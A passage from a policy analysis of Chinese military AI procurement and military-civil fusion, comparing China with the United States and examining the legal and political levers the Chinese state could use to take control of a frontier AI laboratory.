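Of the 2,857 notices, 2,090 list a price, and those prices total $535.5 million over two years. China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. Even if it were only $300 billion, these contracts would make up about 0.09 percent of it each year. China's military leaders put AI at the centre of their plans, so the military is surely spending more than that on AI, and most of the money must be going through channels outside the study's data.

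The study concludes that AI purchasing grew significantly. A batch of notices from January to April 2023 is missing, so the researchers compare May to December of each year. They found 1,039 notices in 2023 and 1,249 in 2024 and call this an increase of 16 percent. It is easy to check:

- The increase is 1,249 − 1,039 = 210 notices.
- As a share of the starting number, that is 210 ÷ 1,039 = 0.202, or 20 percent.
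- As a share of the final number, it is 210 ÷ 1,249 = 0.168, so the researchers may have divided by the wrong year.

They also count May to December as seven months instead of eight. These errors are small, and the correct figure makes the growth look slightly stronger.

The stated value of the contracts grew more slowly than the number of notices. For the same months, it rose from $162.8 million to $183.2 million, the 12.5 percent increase the study reports. If the share of notices with a price stayed the same, the average contract shrank by about 6 percent. The 569 notices from the months outside this comparison, January to April of both years, are a fifth of all notices but account for $189.5 million, more than a third of the total value. A few big contracts could therefore probably produce or wipe out a 12.5 percent rise.

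The number of notices could rise without any growth in purchases if army units began publishing more of what they had always bought. Two years of data, four months of which are damaged, are also too little to establish a trend.

### What the PLA asks for

Requests are more informative than award notices, which often contain little more than a title, a winner and a price. For its companion study of February 2026, CSET examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. It had sorted them by the same method and translated them with a language model. The researchers read a large subset themselves and returned to the Chinese text for their analysis. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

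One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages from public sources into a "fake sample library". An operator could search the library by keyword and put faces from it onto people in other videos. Another request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Several asked for AI that could recognise underwater objects from sonar data, which would help the PLA find American submarines. Other requests were much more routine, such as translating Ukrainian documents, predicting fog at sea and reading number plates at the gates of bases.

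Many of the buyers wanted the work finished within three to six months, and most offered fairly small budgets. CSET found no requests for major weapons systems and thinks many of these purchases were trials or prototypes. The deadlines support that view, because a company can adapt existing software in six months but is unlikely to build a dependable system for commanding 80 aircraft from scratch. A small contract for an alarming product may mean only that a unit wanted to see whether the idea worked. Cheap trials are still useful, because a buyer that runs many of them can drop the failures and spend more on whatever succeeds.

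CSET also reports that the PLA wants software to support decisions partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement. This doubt gives the PLA a strong motive to rely on a capable AI system, despite its official position that AI cannot replace commanders.

Some rules in the requests work against the aims of fusion. Many requests require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes young companies. DeepSeek, founded in 2023, could not have met that condition in the period studied. The PLA was still able to request DeepSeek's models because other companies can install them.

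Some of the requests are ambiguous. The Chinese word 目标 can mean a target to be attacked or an object to be detected, so a request for "target detection" in space may only involve tracking satellites. Some requests are for an "algorithm" but don't specify whether it involves AI. CSET says it included most of the doubtful cases. It also withholds references to the original documents, which are no longer online and which it considers sensitive, so other researchers need its help to check its readings.

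The ratio of the 2,857 awards to the 9,000 requests, about a third, does not measure how often requests lead to contracts. CSET's "requests" include early statements of intent, calls for price quotations and formal tenders, so a single purchase may produce several of them. Some awards never become public, and others fall in the months missing from the award study.

### Chinese models named in military requests

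*Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, brings the record closer to China's leading AI laboratories. The report is not mainly about the PLA. The Select Committee's announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), describes an inquiry into American companies that build Chinese open-weight models into their products. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says the findings draw on hearings, classified briefings and government advisories. The two Republican chairmen want to keep such models out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to stress the models' military connections.

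The committees also went through Chinese military purchasing records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five notices that they cite:

| Date | Models named | What the military wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model for a military office network that could be adapted for local use |
| January 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with both models |
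| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, MiniMax | Models to write software and build AI agents on an internal network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with writing medical records, checking their quality and making clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | A model for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" |

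These notices are good evidence that the PLA wants the best civilian models and expects to find uses for them in offices and cyber training. As with ChatBIT, they do little to show that the developers are helping, because all five companies publish model weights. At least three of the notices call for models that run on the military's own networks or machines, which an outside user can set up without the developer's help. Airbnb, for example, told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support and has never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one.

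The May notice also names four model families for one project. A buyer willing to consider four suppliers' models probably doesn't depend on a special relationship with any of them. The notice was also a request for comments, which normally comes before a call for bids, so the project may be a long way from a working system.

News coverage can easily lose these distinctions. IANS reported that the cyber range notice described what the military wanted to buy, and that the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek. On the same day, the trade site ChinaTechNews published *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a rewritten agency story. Its headline presents a purchase request as actual use, and its first sentence says the military is "actively using" DeepSeek and Qwen for cyber training. The next sentence says only that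 the military "sought" servers for them.

### The visits to Zhipu

The committees also found that individuals associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The bureau's work is thought to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. According to IANS, the committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

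American intelligence agencies generally use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated well enough to justify higher confidence. If the committees used the term the same way, the channel is a reasonable inference but not an established fact. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they have published.

The visits are more interesting than the purchasing notices because nobody has to visit a company to download a model it has already published. A cyber unit would also have an obvious interest in Zhipu's models. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified one of them as the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber operations. The visitors may have wanted engineering help, a customized model or an early look at an unreleased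 one, but they may also have come to recruit staff, warn the company about its security or hear a sales pitch that led nowhere. Repeated visits make some kind of relationship more likely, but they do not show that Zhipu gave the bureau anything.

### What the public record leaves out

None of the studies can count classified purchases, which probably include the most sensitive work and much of the most expensive, so public totals are too low. The public records probably also overstate the share of private newcomers, because the PLA publishes its requests partly to attract new suppliers. They can miss some private work too, since private firms that do well can receive later contracts by invitation. But the state groups' dominance of major weapons suggests that they also get most of the large secret contracts.

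This gap is especially important for AGI. If a Chinese laboratory gave the army an unreleased frontier model, the PLA would be unlikely to announce it on a procurement website, so the lack of a notice is very weak evidence that no handover has happened. Whether the Chinese state could take control of a laboratory's best model depends more on its legal and political power over companies than on its purchasing habits.

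Even for open purchases, the records usually don't show whether a product arrived, worked or reached ordinary units. A request shows only that someone in the PLA wanted the product, and an award notice shows only that a supplier agreed to provide it. CSET says the requests it studied do not reveal whether any of the projects produced something the PLA adopted, and that it has no information on how the systems performed.

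A later contract to maintain or upgrade a system would be better evidence of adoption, because an army has little reason to pay for the upkeep of something it never received. Repeat orders from several units would be stronger evidence, especially if they were larger than the first. Reports of soldiers training with the system would also help, although official media have an interest in making new equipment look ready. There is strong evidence of adoption for Tengden's TB-001, which the Rocket Force has flown near Japan and Taiwan. For the deepfake library and the system to control 80 aircraft, the only public evidence so far is the request.

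## How to measure whether fusion works, with the United States as the comparison

American officials have often described military-civil fusion (MCF) as though it were already complete. As vice president, Mike Pence said that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, thought it "very difficult and in many cases impossible" to deal with China's high-tech sector without helping its armed forces (quoted in Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, 2021). Chinese defence scholars, by contrast, have put their own country's integration at less than half the American level. Kania and Laskai report in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief from the Washington think tank CNAS, that Chinese leaders and experts still regard the United States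 as the most "fused" country.

An official who wants to restrict Chinese companies has a reason to describe fusion as strong, while a scholar who wants Beijing to reform the arms industry has a reason to describe it as weak. Judging between these accounts requires a measure that works for both China and the United States.

### Indicators that mislead

One obvious measure of fusion is the share of an arms group's revenue that comes from civilian goods. By this measure, China had almost perfect fusion in the 1990s. In the middle of the decade, former weapons factories made 70 percent of the country's taxis and about 65 percent of its motorcycles, and by the end of it roughly 80 to 90 percent of the defence industry's output by value was civilian.

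In one of the roundtable's essays, Bitzinger finds that hardly any of this helped the army. Many of the converted factories lost money. Aircraft plants bought advanced machine tools for airliner work, but the foreign sellers barred their military use. Shipyards learned to build cargo ships, which taught them little about warships. If an arms maker also sells refrigerators, we can't tell from its sales figures whether its military and civilian businesses have learned anything from each other.

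Political attention is also a poor indicator of whether fusion works. The government had set up more than 30 industrial demonstration bases for fusion by 2022, and Xi put himself in charge of the policy. Kania and Laskai see this attention as a sign that fusion was weak, since leaders would have had less reason to intervene if civilian technology had already been reaching the army. They are probably right about the motive, but the attention could have fixed some of the problems, and counting bases and speeches can't show whether it did.

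Looking at the weapons is not enough either, because a warship may be better as a result of a bigger budget or a stolen design rather than the work of a commercial shipyard.

### Ding's four channels

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed a more direct measure in April 2025. Ding looks for movement between the civilian and defence sectors in research, technology and know-how, facilities, and finance. He uses comparable indicators as proxies for each of these four channels and combines the results into a total for each country. The American total is nearly three times China's, which roughly fits the Chinese scholars' estimate.

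Ding also tried the measure on the Soviet Union. The Soviet arms industry made many consumer goods, including nearly all the country's televisions, but secrecy kept its technology from the rest of the economy. This makes the Soviet Union a good test, because an indicator based on civilian sales would make its military and civilian sectors look well integrated, while a measure of what moves between them should show that they were not.

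One indicator is the share of private firms that can do defence work. In China, about 22,000 of 27 million private firms are licensed to do it, while in the United States, nearly 60,000 of 6 million can.

- China: 22,000 ÷ 27,000,000 = 0.08 percent, or about one firm in 1,200.
- United States: 60,000 ÷ 6,000,000 = 1 percent, or one firm in 100.

The American share is about 12 times as large, but the size of the gap depends heavily on who counts as a defence supplier. Liao and Arostegui (2026) say in *Can the 15th Five-Year Plan Fix the People's Liberation Army's Procurement Bottlenecks?* that China had approved only about 2,000 civilian firms by 2019, which would make the American share about 135 times as large. Kania and Laskai give about 1,000 private holders of the weapons production licence in 2016, and warn that this leaves out firms whose work does not require one. China trails badly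 on all three figures, but they probably count different permissions in different years, so they should not be read as a trend.

The denominators are rough too, because most of the 27 million Chinese firms are presumably shops, restaurants and other businesses that a military would have no reason to license. A comparison of technology companies alone would be more useful. Chinese experts estimated in 2019 that 2 percent of the country's private high-tech firms did defence work, mostly in supporting roles.

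Patent citations are another indicator. Inventors may cite the patents they build on, so a defence patent that cites civilian ones is some evidence that civilian knowledge has entered military research. The average Chinese defence patent cites 2.9 civilian patents, compared with 9.3 for the average American one.

*Guns and butter* (Wang, 2025) makes such a count from 116,097 defence-related patents, all those published between 2012 and 2022 that were still active. For each one, Wang identified the civilian patents it cited ("backward spillover", which corresponds to spin-on) and the civilian patents that later cited it ("forward spillover", which corresponds to spin-off), then kept only the links between organisations in the same country. Wang concludes that China can produce these flows on a large scale but inefficiently, and that talk of an "authoritarian advantage" should be toned down.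 If present trends continue, Wang expects the United States to hold a lasting lead, above all in its defence sector's ability to draw on civilian technology.

Wang admits that the measure is noisy. Comparing these two countries is especially difficult because American law requires patent applicants to disclose relevant earlier work they know about, while in China examiners add most citations. American patents of all kinds therefore tend to cite more. If the typical American patent cited three times as many patents as the typical Chinese one, that difference could explain nearly all of the gap between 2.9 and 9.3. Civilian citations as a share of all citations would be a fairer comparison. The measure also omits patents that governments keep secret, which may include some of the most important military inventions.

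Ding also compares how much military purchasing is open to competition. A civilian firm with a better product cannot win a contract if the army never invites rival bids. But even an open competition can have a predictable winner. In the PLA's public AI contracts, for example, McFaul and colleagues found that many winners were private but state-owned firms took most of the money.

Another indicator is where defence engineers studied. Engineers bring a new employer know-how, contacts, habits and some idea of what people outside the arms industry can do. The industry gets less of this if nearly all its engineers come from a few defence schools. CSET's employment data showed that most of the elite-university graduates hired by China's state defence companies come from the Seven Sons. The arms industry therefore has a steady supply of trained engineers, but relatively few who know the civilian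 technology sector first-hand.

### Facilities and finance

Shared facilities can mean a single plant that makes military and civilian goods with the same workers and machines, a company that runs separate production lines under one management, or a whole industry that draws on the same research. Bitzinger considers the last of these the most rewarding.

Shipbuilding is China's best example of fusion working. From the mid-1990s its commercial yards built huge dry docks, bought computerised cutting and welding tools, and more than doubled their capacity. Partnerships with Japanese, South Korean and German firms gave them advanced designs. China builds most of its warships at the same yards, so the navy got better ships from an expansion that merchant customers had largely paid for.

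In the aircraft industry, by contrast, commercial and military aircraft came from separate plants and often separate companies, with little sign of contact between them. They also share less technology than one might expect, apart from helicopters and perhaps transport planes. Private firms that want to enter defence work often can't get access to large test facilities and scientific instruments, which the state groups control.

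Kania and Laskai count more than 35 MCF investment funds founded since 2015, with planned capital of over $68.5 billion. They caution that some funds seem not to have spent what they raised, and that some may have claimed more than they ever had. It is also unclear how much of the money went to new companies and how much returned to the state arms groups. Money that a state fund gives to a state arms maker does nothing for integration, so a useful measure of finance would track which firms received the money and whether they were new to defence.

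### How far to trust the total

The most serious problem with Ding's comparison is the age of the data. Several of the Chinese figures date from 2007 to 2013, before Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015. They are good evidence that China started far behind, but they can't show whether the policy worked.

Since then, the PLA has opened public bidding platforms, starting in 2015, and in 2016 it broke up the General Armaments Department, which had controlled research, development and purchasing and had a reputation for corruption. Newer figures would probably raise China's score, though perhaps only slightly. The share of private high-tech firms in defence work was under 1 percent in 2010 and about 2 percent in 2019. Kania and Laskai call this marginal progress, which is a little harsh, since the share at least doubled while the sector was growing. Still, if the share kept doubling every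 nine years, it would reach only 8 percent in 2037.

Measuring what the policy itself achieved requires comparing companies before and after it. *Modernizing a giant* (Dupont-Sinhsattanak, 2025) comes close to this, using case studies and the accounts of listed Chinese companies. It finds that MCF pushed state-owned enterprises to become more efficient and return to their core businesses, while private firms gradually entered the industry. But the state firms kept larger subsidies and better connections to the national research system. The private firms became suppliers to the state conglomerates, which are still the only companies able to assemble advanced weapons. The improvement is real but modest for a policy so closely associated with Xi.

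The weights are also a choice, because the data don't determine whether research should count more than finance or whether all four channels should count equally. If the American level is set at 100 for each of the two indicators with firm numbers, China scores 31 on patent citations and 8 on licensed firms, so a weighted average of the two could fall anywhere between 8 and 31.

| Weight on patents | Weight on firms | China's score (US = 100) |
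|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 25 |
| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 75% | 14 |

This is an illustration, not Ding's own calculation. China's score nearly halves between the top row and the bottom one, but no set of weights puts it ahead, because it trails on both indicators. The ranking of the two countries is therefore much safer to quote than the "nearly three times" figure.

Comparing domestic links can also miss what may be the policy's main achievement. In the roundtable's essay on procurement, Evron argues that MCF has helped the PLA most by bringing in advanced foreign know-how, often through civilian companies and universities that can deal with foreigners more easily than an arms maker can. Wang's count deliberately excludes links between countries, which is reasonable in a study of how well each country uses its own technology. As a result, a Chinese defence patent that builds on an American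 civilian one adds nothing to China's score, even though the PLA benefits.

Evron would also judge MCF by whether the armed forces get enough equipment of adequate quality, on time and within budget, and can maintain it afterwards. MCF does poorly by this standard. It concentrates on research and development and has done much less for production and maintenance, so Evron expects it to have only a limited effect on how well the PLA could fight. A country whose weapons draw on many civilian patents could still struggle to maintain those weapons.

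### Whether AI is an exception

An average over the whole defence industry hides large differences between technologies, as ships and aircraft show. Military and commercial electronics have long been unusually well integrated. Bitzinger describes a "digital triangle" of the PLA, commercial technology companies and state research institutes, in which the PLA could buy ordinary commercial products and benefit directly from an industry that competed worldwide.

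AI is more like electronics than fighter aircraft, because much of it is software, which costs almost nothing to copy, and many of its military uses differ little from civilian ones. Kania has suggested that fusion may be especially effective in AI, robotics and quantum technology, and in new domains such as space and the deep sea. *Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Military* (Bresnick and McFaul, 2025) likewise describes civilian innovation moving rapidly into the armed forces, with AI and autonomous systems among the main aims.

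Ding's indicators would not capture some of this movement. When a PLA unit installs an open-weight model, the developer needs no licence, the army may hold no competition, and no defence patent has to cite anything. Because such models have spread since 2023, a score built on older figures probably understates how much civilian AI the PLA can use. The same is true of the American score, because the Pentagon can download the same models.

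But AI has its own obstacles. China's largest technology companies raised much of their money abroad, so Kania and Laskai expected the limits on foreign ownership to keep many of them out of formal defence work. The cybersecurity company Qihoo 360 moved its listing from the New York Stock Exchange to China, apparently to show its loyalty. Officials could make exceptions for a company they badly wanted, but Kania and Laskai found them reluctant to work with firms that had overseas ties.

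The large Chinese companies also have commercial reasons for caution. Alibaba or Tencent could lose foreign customers by working openly with the PLA, and civilian work usually pays better. American technology companies have been much keener on military work. Amazon and Microsoft competed for a Pentagon cloud computing contract, and Google kept looking for military work after it withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2021, the American military had closer working relationships with the companies that build advanced AI than the PLA did.

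### Myths, realities and the case for taking fusion seriously

Kania and Laskai organised their 2021 brief around four "myths": that Xi invented the policy, that it gives China a decisive advantage, that the law obliges companies to take part, and that nearly every company already does.

Kania and Laskai show most clearly that the legal claim is wrong. The investor Peter Thiel had said that an amendment to China's constitution required researchers to share all their work with the PLA. The amendment was to the Communist Party's charter, which binds only Party members, and it merely listed MCF among several strategies for them to carry out. China's defence, security and intelligence laws do impose duties to assist the state, but in vague terms, and Kania and Laskai found no statute that made participation in MCF compulsory. The legislature put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in 2012 and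 had a draft by 2018, but it had still not published one in January 2026, according to Liao and Arostegui. If Chinese companies already had to hand over their technology, it is hard to see why officials would spend years on a law to encourage them to do so.

Kania and Laskai accept that the Party can force a company to hand over a particular technology without any law, and that the company has little chance of winning in court or appealing to the press. But they argue that officials can't run an arms industry this way, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of components from thousands of suppliers, many of which have to cooperate willingly for years. Companies also find ways to resist. When regulators asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, it printed the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba at first refused to give the central bank data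 for a credit-scoring programme.

These examples date from before 2021, and the Party has since increased its control over technology companies. The argument about components also applies less well to AI than to aircraft. A trained model's weights are files, so a low average level of integration would not stop the state from seizing one laboratory's work.

CNAS (2021) also published a shorter version of the argument, in which Kania and Laskai stress that the worry about MCF is legitimate, because Chinese companies have on several occasions acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. Kania and Laskai object to careless use of the MCF label. For example, the Trump administration tried to ban TikTok partly because it considered the app's owner an active participant in MCF, but produced little evidence of harm to national security.

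Others thought this scepticism went too far. Emily Weinstein, a China analyst then at CSET, warned in Foreign Policy in February 2021 against underestimating the policy. Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024) argue in *Beyond Fusion* that fusion has already given China military capabilities and a larger share of world markets. Liao and Arostegui, who are otherwise critical, credit the integration of universities, private firms and research institutes with helping to produce hypersonic gliders, drone swarms and AI-enabled command systems.

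The drone swarms are good evidence for this view, since China has a large commercial drone industry to draw on. The hypersonic weapons are weaker evidence, because there is little civilian demand for a hypersonic glider and the state missile institutes would probably have built one without MCF. A larger share of world markets could also come from ordinary industrial policy. To credit fusion with a weapon or an export success, one needs to show what passed between the civilian and military sectors, and Ding's channels are meant for this purpose.

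Bitzinger is often grouped with Weinstein because he calls MCF "much more ambitious and far-reaching" than any current American effort. But he is comparing ambitions, and in the same essay he concludes that there is "no certainty" that MCF will work better than earlier attempts. He describes China as only at the start of a process that could take decades. This is compatible with Ding's result, because a government whose army gets little from civilian industry has more to gain from an ambitious policy than one whose army has bought from private companies for generations.

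Chinese planners have copied American institutions for the same reason. The PLA has run open competitions like those of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and opened an office in Shenzhen that resembles the Pentagon's outreach unit for technology companies. Kania and Laskai think the PLA will struggle to copy the legal protections that let an American company work with the government without much fear of losing its technology to a state-owned rival.

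### Monopoly and secrecy

The ten state-owned conglomerates that dominate arms production have privileged access to state credit and chief executives with the rank of vice-minister, which gives them leverage over the officers who are supposed to supervise them. Liao and Arostegui say that the resulting contracts often have vague specifications, undemanding performance targets and flexible delivery dates. A newcomer gains little from having a better product if the buyer hasn't defined what it needs.

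The Chinese government has tried to create competition before. In the late 1990s it split each of the five main arms groups into two competing halves, and in 2005 it ordered the military to admit civilian companies as suppliers, particularly of parts and components. Evron finds that the basic problems persisted after both reforms. Xi has shown little interest in breaking up the conglomerates, which he regards as pillars of the economy. Yet they are inefficient. Liao and Arostegui cite a 2024 CSIS study of the Chinese companies among the world's 500 largest, in which state-owned firms earned 1.2 percent on their assets and private ones 3.2 percent. That comparison covers every industry, but there is no obvious reason to think arms makers are better run than state-owned banks or steelworks.

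Secrecy also protects the conglomerates. The army has to tell private suppliers what it needs in order to attract them. In the roundtable's third essay, Yang argues that the Party's preference for secrecy, which has grown under Xi, makes this harder. When security and economic interests conflict, the state usually chooses security. Companies also worry that a state group might copy a new design if they show it, because intellectual property is poorly protected.

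Even with all these rules, classified information still leaks. In 2024, China Far East International Tendering was implicated in a major leak while handling purchases for a PLA unit. The company presented itself as a civilian contractor but was a subsidiary of the state electronics group CETC. Counting it as a private firm would overstate both the number of newcomers and the amount of fusion.

The PLA is also short of qualified officers to supervise private suppliers. It stations representatives at factories to check contracts and quality. By 2022 about 80 percent of these representatives were civilian employees, many straight from private industry, and even state media said they needed substantial retraining. The problem is worst at private firms, which have less experience with military rules than the state groups.

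### Corruption and the purges

Corruption especially hurts newcomers because it rewards old connections. Kania and Laskai write that graft and familiarity seem to have led senior officers to keep buying from the state groups even when private companies had something better. A 2020 international index gave China's military procurement 24 out of 100 for its safeguards against corruption, compared with an Asia-Pacific average of 48.

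Xi's investigators have removed successive groups of procurement officials. In 2023 and 2024 they removed Li Shangfu, who had run the PLA's Equipment Development Department, along with the leaders of the Rocket Force and several arms executives. In October 2025 the Party purged nine more senior officers. Shortly afterwards Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, called in the People's Daily for stricter control of military purchasing.

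Within a year, Zhang had fallen too. The Party expelled him and another general, Liu Zhenli, in September 2026. Associated Press' *China expels 2 top military leaders accused of corruption* (2026) reports that the accusations included disloyalty, and CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026) quotes the state news agency, Xinhua, on the "exceptionally large sums of money" involved. Zhang had once run the PLA's equipment system, so the case bore directly on the army's relationship with its suppliers.

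A larger round followed on 29 October. *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026) counts 33 expulsions from the Party and says that only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission were still filled. Radio Free Asia's Chinese-language report *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) counts 34 disciplinary cases. Sixteen came from the commission and the bodies under it, and another four involved heads of the nuclear, space and other defence industries. Scholars told Radio Free Asia that many of the arms-industry cases were probably connected with Zhang.

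The number of expulsions is a poor measure of corruption, because the Party also uses corruption charges against people it considers disloyal. Still, these cases are hard to reconcile with Kania and Laskai's judgement in 2021 that corruption was the one old obstacle Xi had confronted head-on. Xi did confront it, but five years later his investigators were still finding it, or at least alleging it, at the top of the procurement system.

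The purges could eventually help private suppliers by removing officers who protected the state groups, but in the short run they more likely hurt those suppliers. An officer who expects to be investigated has little reason to sign an unusual contract with an unknown company, and Liao and Arostegui argue that Xi's campaigns for honesty and loyalty discourage the risk-taking that innovation requires. There is no good data yet on whether contracts with newcomers have slowed since September.

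The investigations are continuing. Zhang Shengmin, one of the commission's remaining members, wrote in the People's Daily on 17 November that oversight should concentrate on areas including major equipment research and development, according to China Daily's *Senior official calls for tougher oversight to root out corruption* (2026). More checks at that stage may well reduce theft, but they would slow the "green channels" that the 15th Five-Year Plan promises will bring civilian research to the army faster.

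## What the Chinese state could do if a company there came close to AGI

Military-civil fusion depends on thousands of companies, and the Chinese state has had trouble getting their technology into the army. It could still succeed in taking control of one AI laboratory, because that would be a much smaller job. The state would need the model's weights, enough chips and perhaps a few hundred people, and it could assign its most capable officials to the work.

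China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, when most of its industry was backward and only a few years after a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949, even though it kept military technology away from its civilian economy. But state employees built both bombs in state institutes. A Chinese AGI would more likely come from a private company, and officials who took over the company could damage the organisation they wanted to use.

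### Whether Beijing is seeking AGI

The Party would be more willing to take over a laboratory if it already wanted AGI, and analysts disagree about whether it does. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in fields such as manufacturing, health care and government services. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke similarly wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that they saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close.

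Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that the Party now sees AGI as attainable and necessary. In Johnson's account, the 2017 AI plan already treated AGI as a research goal. Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed an AGI institute in 2020, and other local governments followed. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the breakthroughs into products.

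Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean AGI or just "general-purpose AI", and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks it could safely be read the second way in 2017. Two of the local schemes that Johnson cites were competitions for applying such AI, which fits Chan's account equally well. Johnson also supports the claim about the Party's views with a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, who doesn't speak for the Party. Both sides cite the same Politburo study session on AI, held in April 2025. Johnson quotes Xi's call there to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", while the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, stresses the official headline's call for an "application-oriented approach".

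The 15th Five-Year Plan is better evidence for Johnson's view. It calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and mentions general-purpose large models separately, so the term probably does mean AGI here. Qian still calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", because AGI does not appear in the plan's summary and policymakers want AI to solve many more immediate problems. Researchers at CSET think the state is pursuing both wide adoption and AGI, and is backing several technical routes to AGI, including brain-inspired systems and robots that learn from the physical world.

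In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes considers four interpretations of China's behaviour and concludes that a messy mix of all four fits best. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it guides Silicon Valley, and it may never do so. This seems right, but it offers limited reassurance, because a government that isn't racing today could change its mind within weeks of seeing a convincing system. Its present priorities mainly affect how early officials would notice such a system and how prepared they would be.

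### Where Chinese models and chips stand

In April 2026, Chan put China's best models "several months or more" behind the American ones. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a gap of roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. On either estimate, a Chinese company could come close to AGI within a year of an American one if both countries kept progressing at the same pace.

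Chinese companies are using AI to speed up their research. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, according to Qian. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

Computing power is China's main weakness in AI. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese-made chips took 41 percent of the country's AI chip market that year, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. But each of these chips is well behind Nvidia's best, and export controls keep Chinese factories from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. A Chinese laboratory close to AGI might therefore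 need more chips than it could buy, so the state could offer it chips as well as threaten it.

### What Chinese law allows

Foreign critics most often cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for this help. Article 17 allows them to requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return afterwards. Anyone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days in detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

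An intelligence agency could easily argue that Article 7 requires a company to hand over a copy of a model the agency wanted for espionage. The law is a poorer basis for running the company, because it deals with help for intelligence work, not ownership or management. There is no well-known case of an agency using the law to obtain an AI model, but the duty of secrecy would make one hard to find.

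The National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 gives the state much broader powers, but only after a formal decision to mobilize. If the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, the legislature's standing committee can decide on full or partial mobilization, which the president then proclaims. The state may then requisition facilities, equipment, premises and other materials from any organisation, in return for compensation. It may also take control of sectors such as telecoms, information networks and energy, and call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defence service. These powers would cover a data centre and most of the engineers who run it.

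China has never declared a national mobilization under this law. Leaders who wanted secrecy would probably avoid declaring one over an AI model, because it would alert foreign governments that something important had happened. But officials have requisitioned goods under other emergency powers. In February 2020 the city of Dali seized surgical masks on their way to Chongqing, but higher authorities made it return them and punished the officials responsible.

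Data law is more useful for a quiet seizure. The Data Security Law of 2021 defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which seems to include a model's weights. It requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Regulators can press a company hard over data, as they did with Didi. The company had once given regulators its data on paper without being punished, but in July 2021, days after it listed its shares in New York, they opened a security review of it and removed its app from Chinese app stores. A year later they fined it about $1.2 billion.

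Export rules let the government stop a company from selling or moving its technology abroad. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technologies. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, then needed Beijing's permission to include its algorithm in any deal. The same rules could keep a frontier model in China, but they would not by themselves give the state a copy.

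### Party committees, state shareholders and travel limits

The Party also has influence inside companies. Its charter requires a Party organisation wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to support its activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee takes part in major decisions. In a private firm, the committee's formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, so it has no clear right to hand over a model, but it can tell officials what the company is doing. In a 2023 American lawsuit, a former ByteDance executive alleged that a Party committee at the company had special access to user data, which ByteDance denied.

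The state also has formal influence over some companies as a shareholder. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund tied to the internet regulator later took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary. Officials seem to have used these "golden shares" mainly to supervise online content. A single director can ask about unannounced projects but can't order engineers to copy a model's weights.

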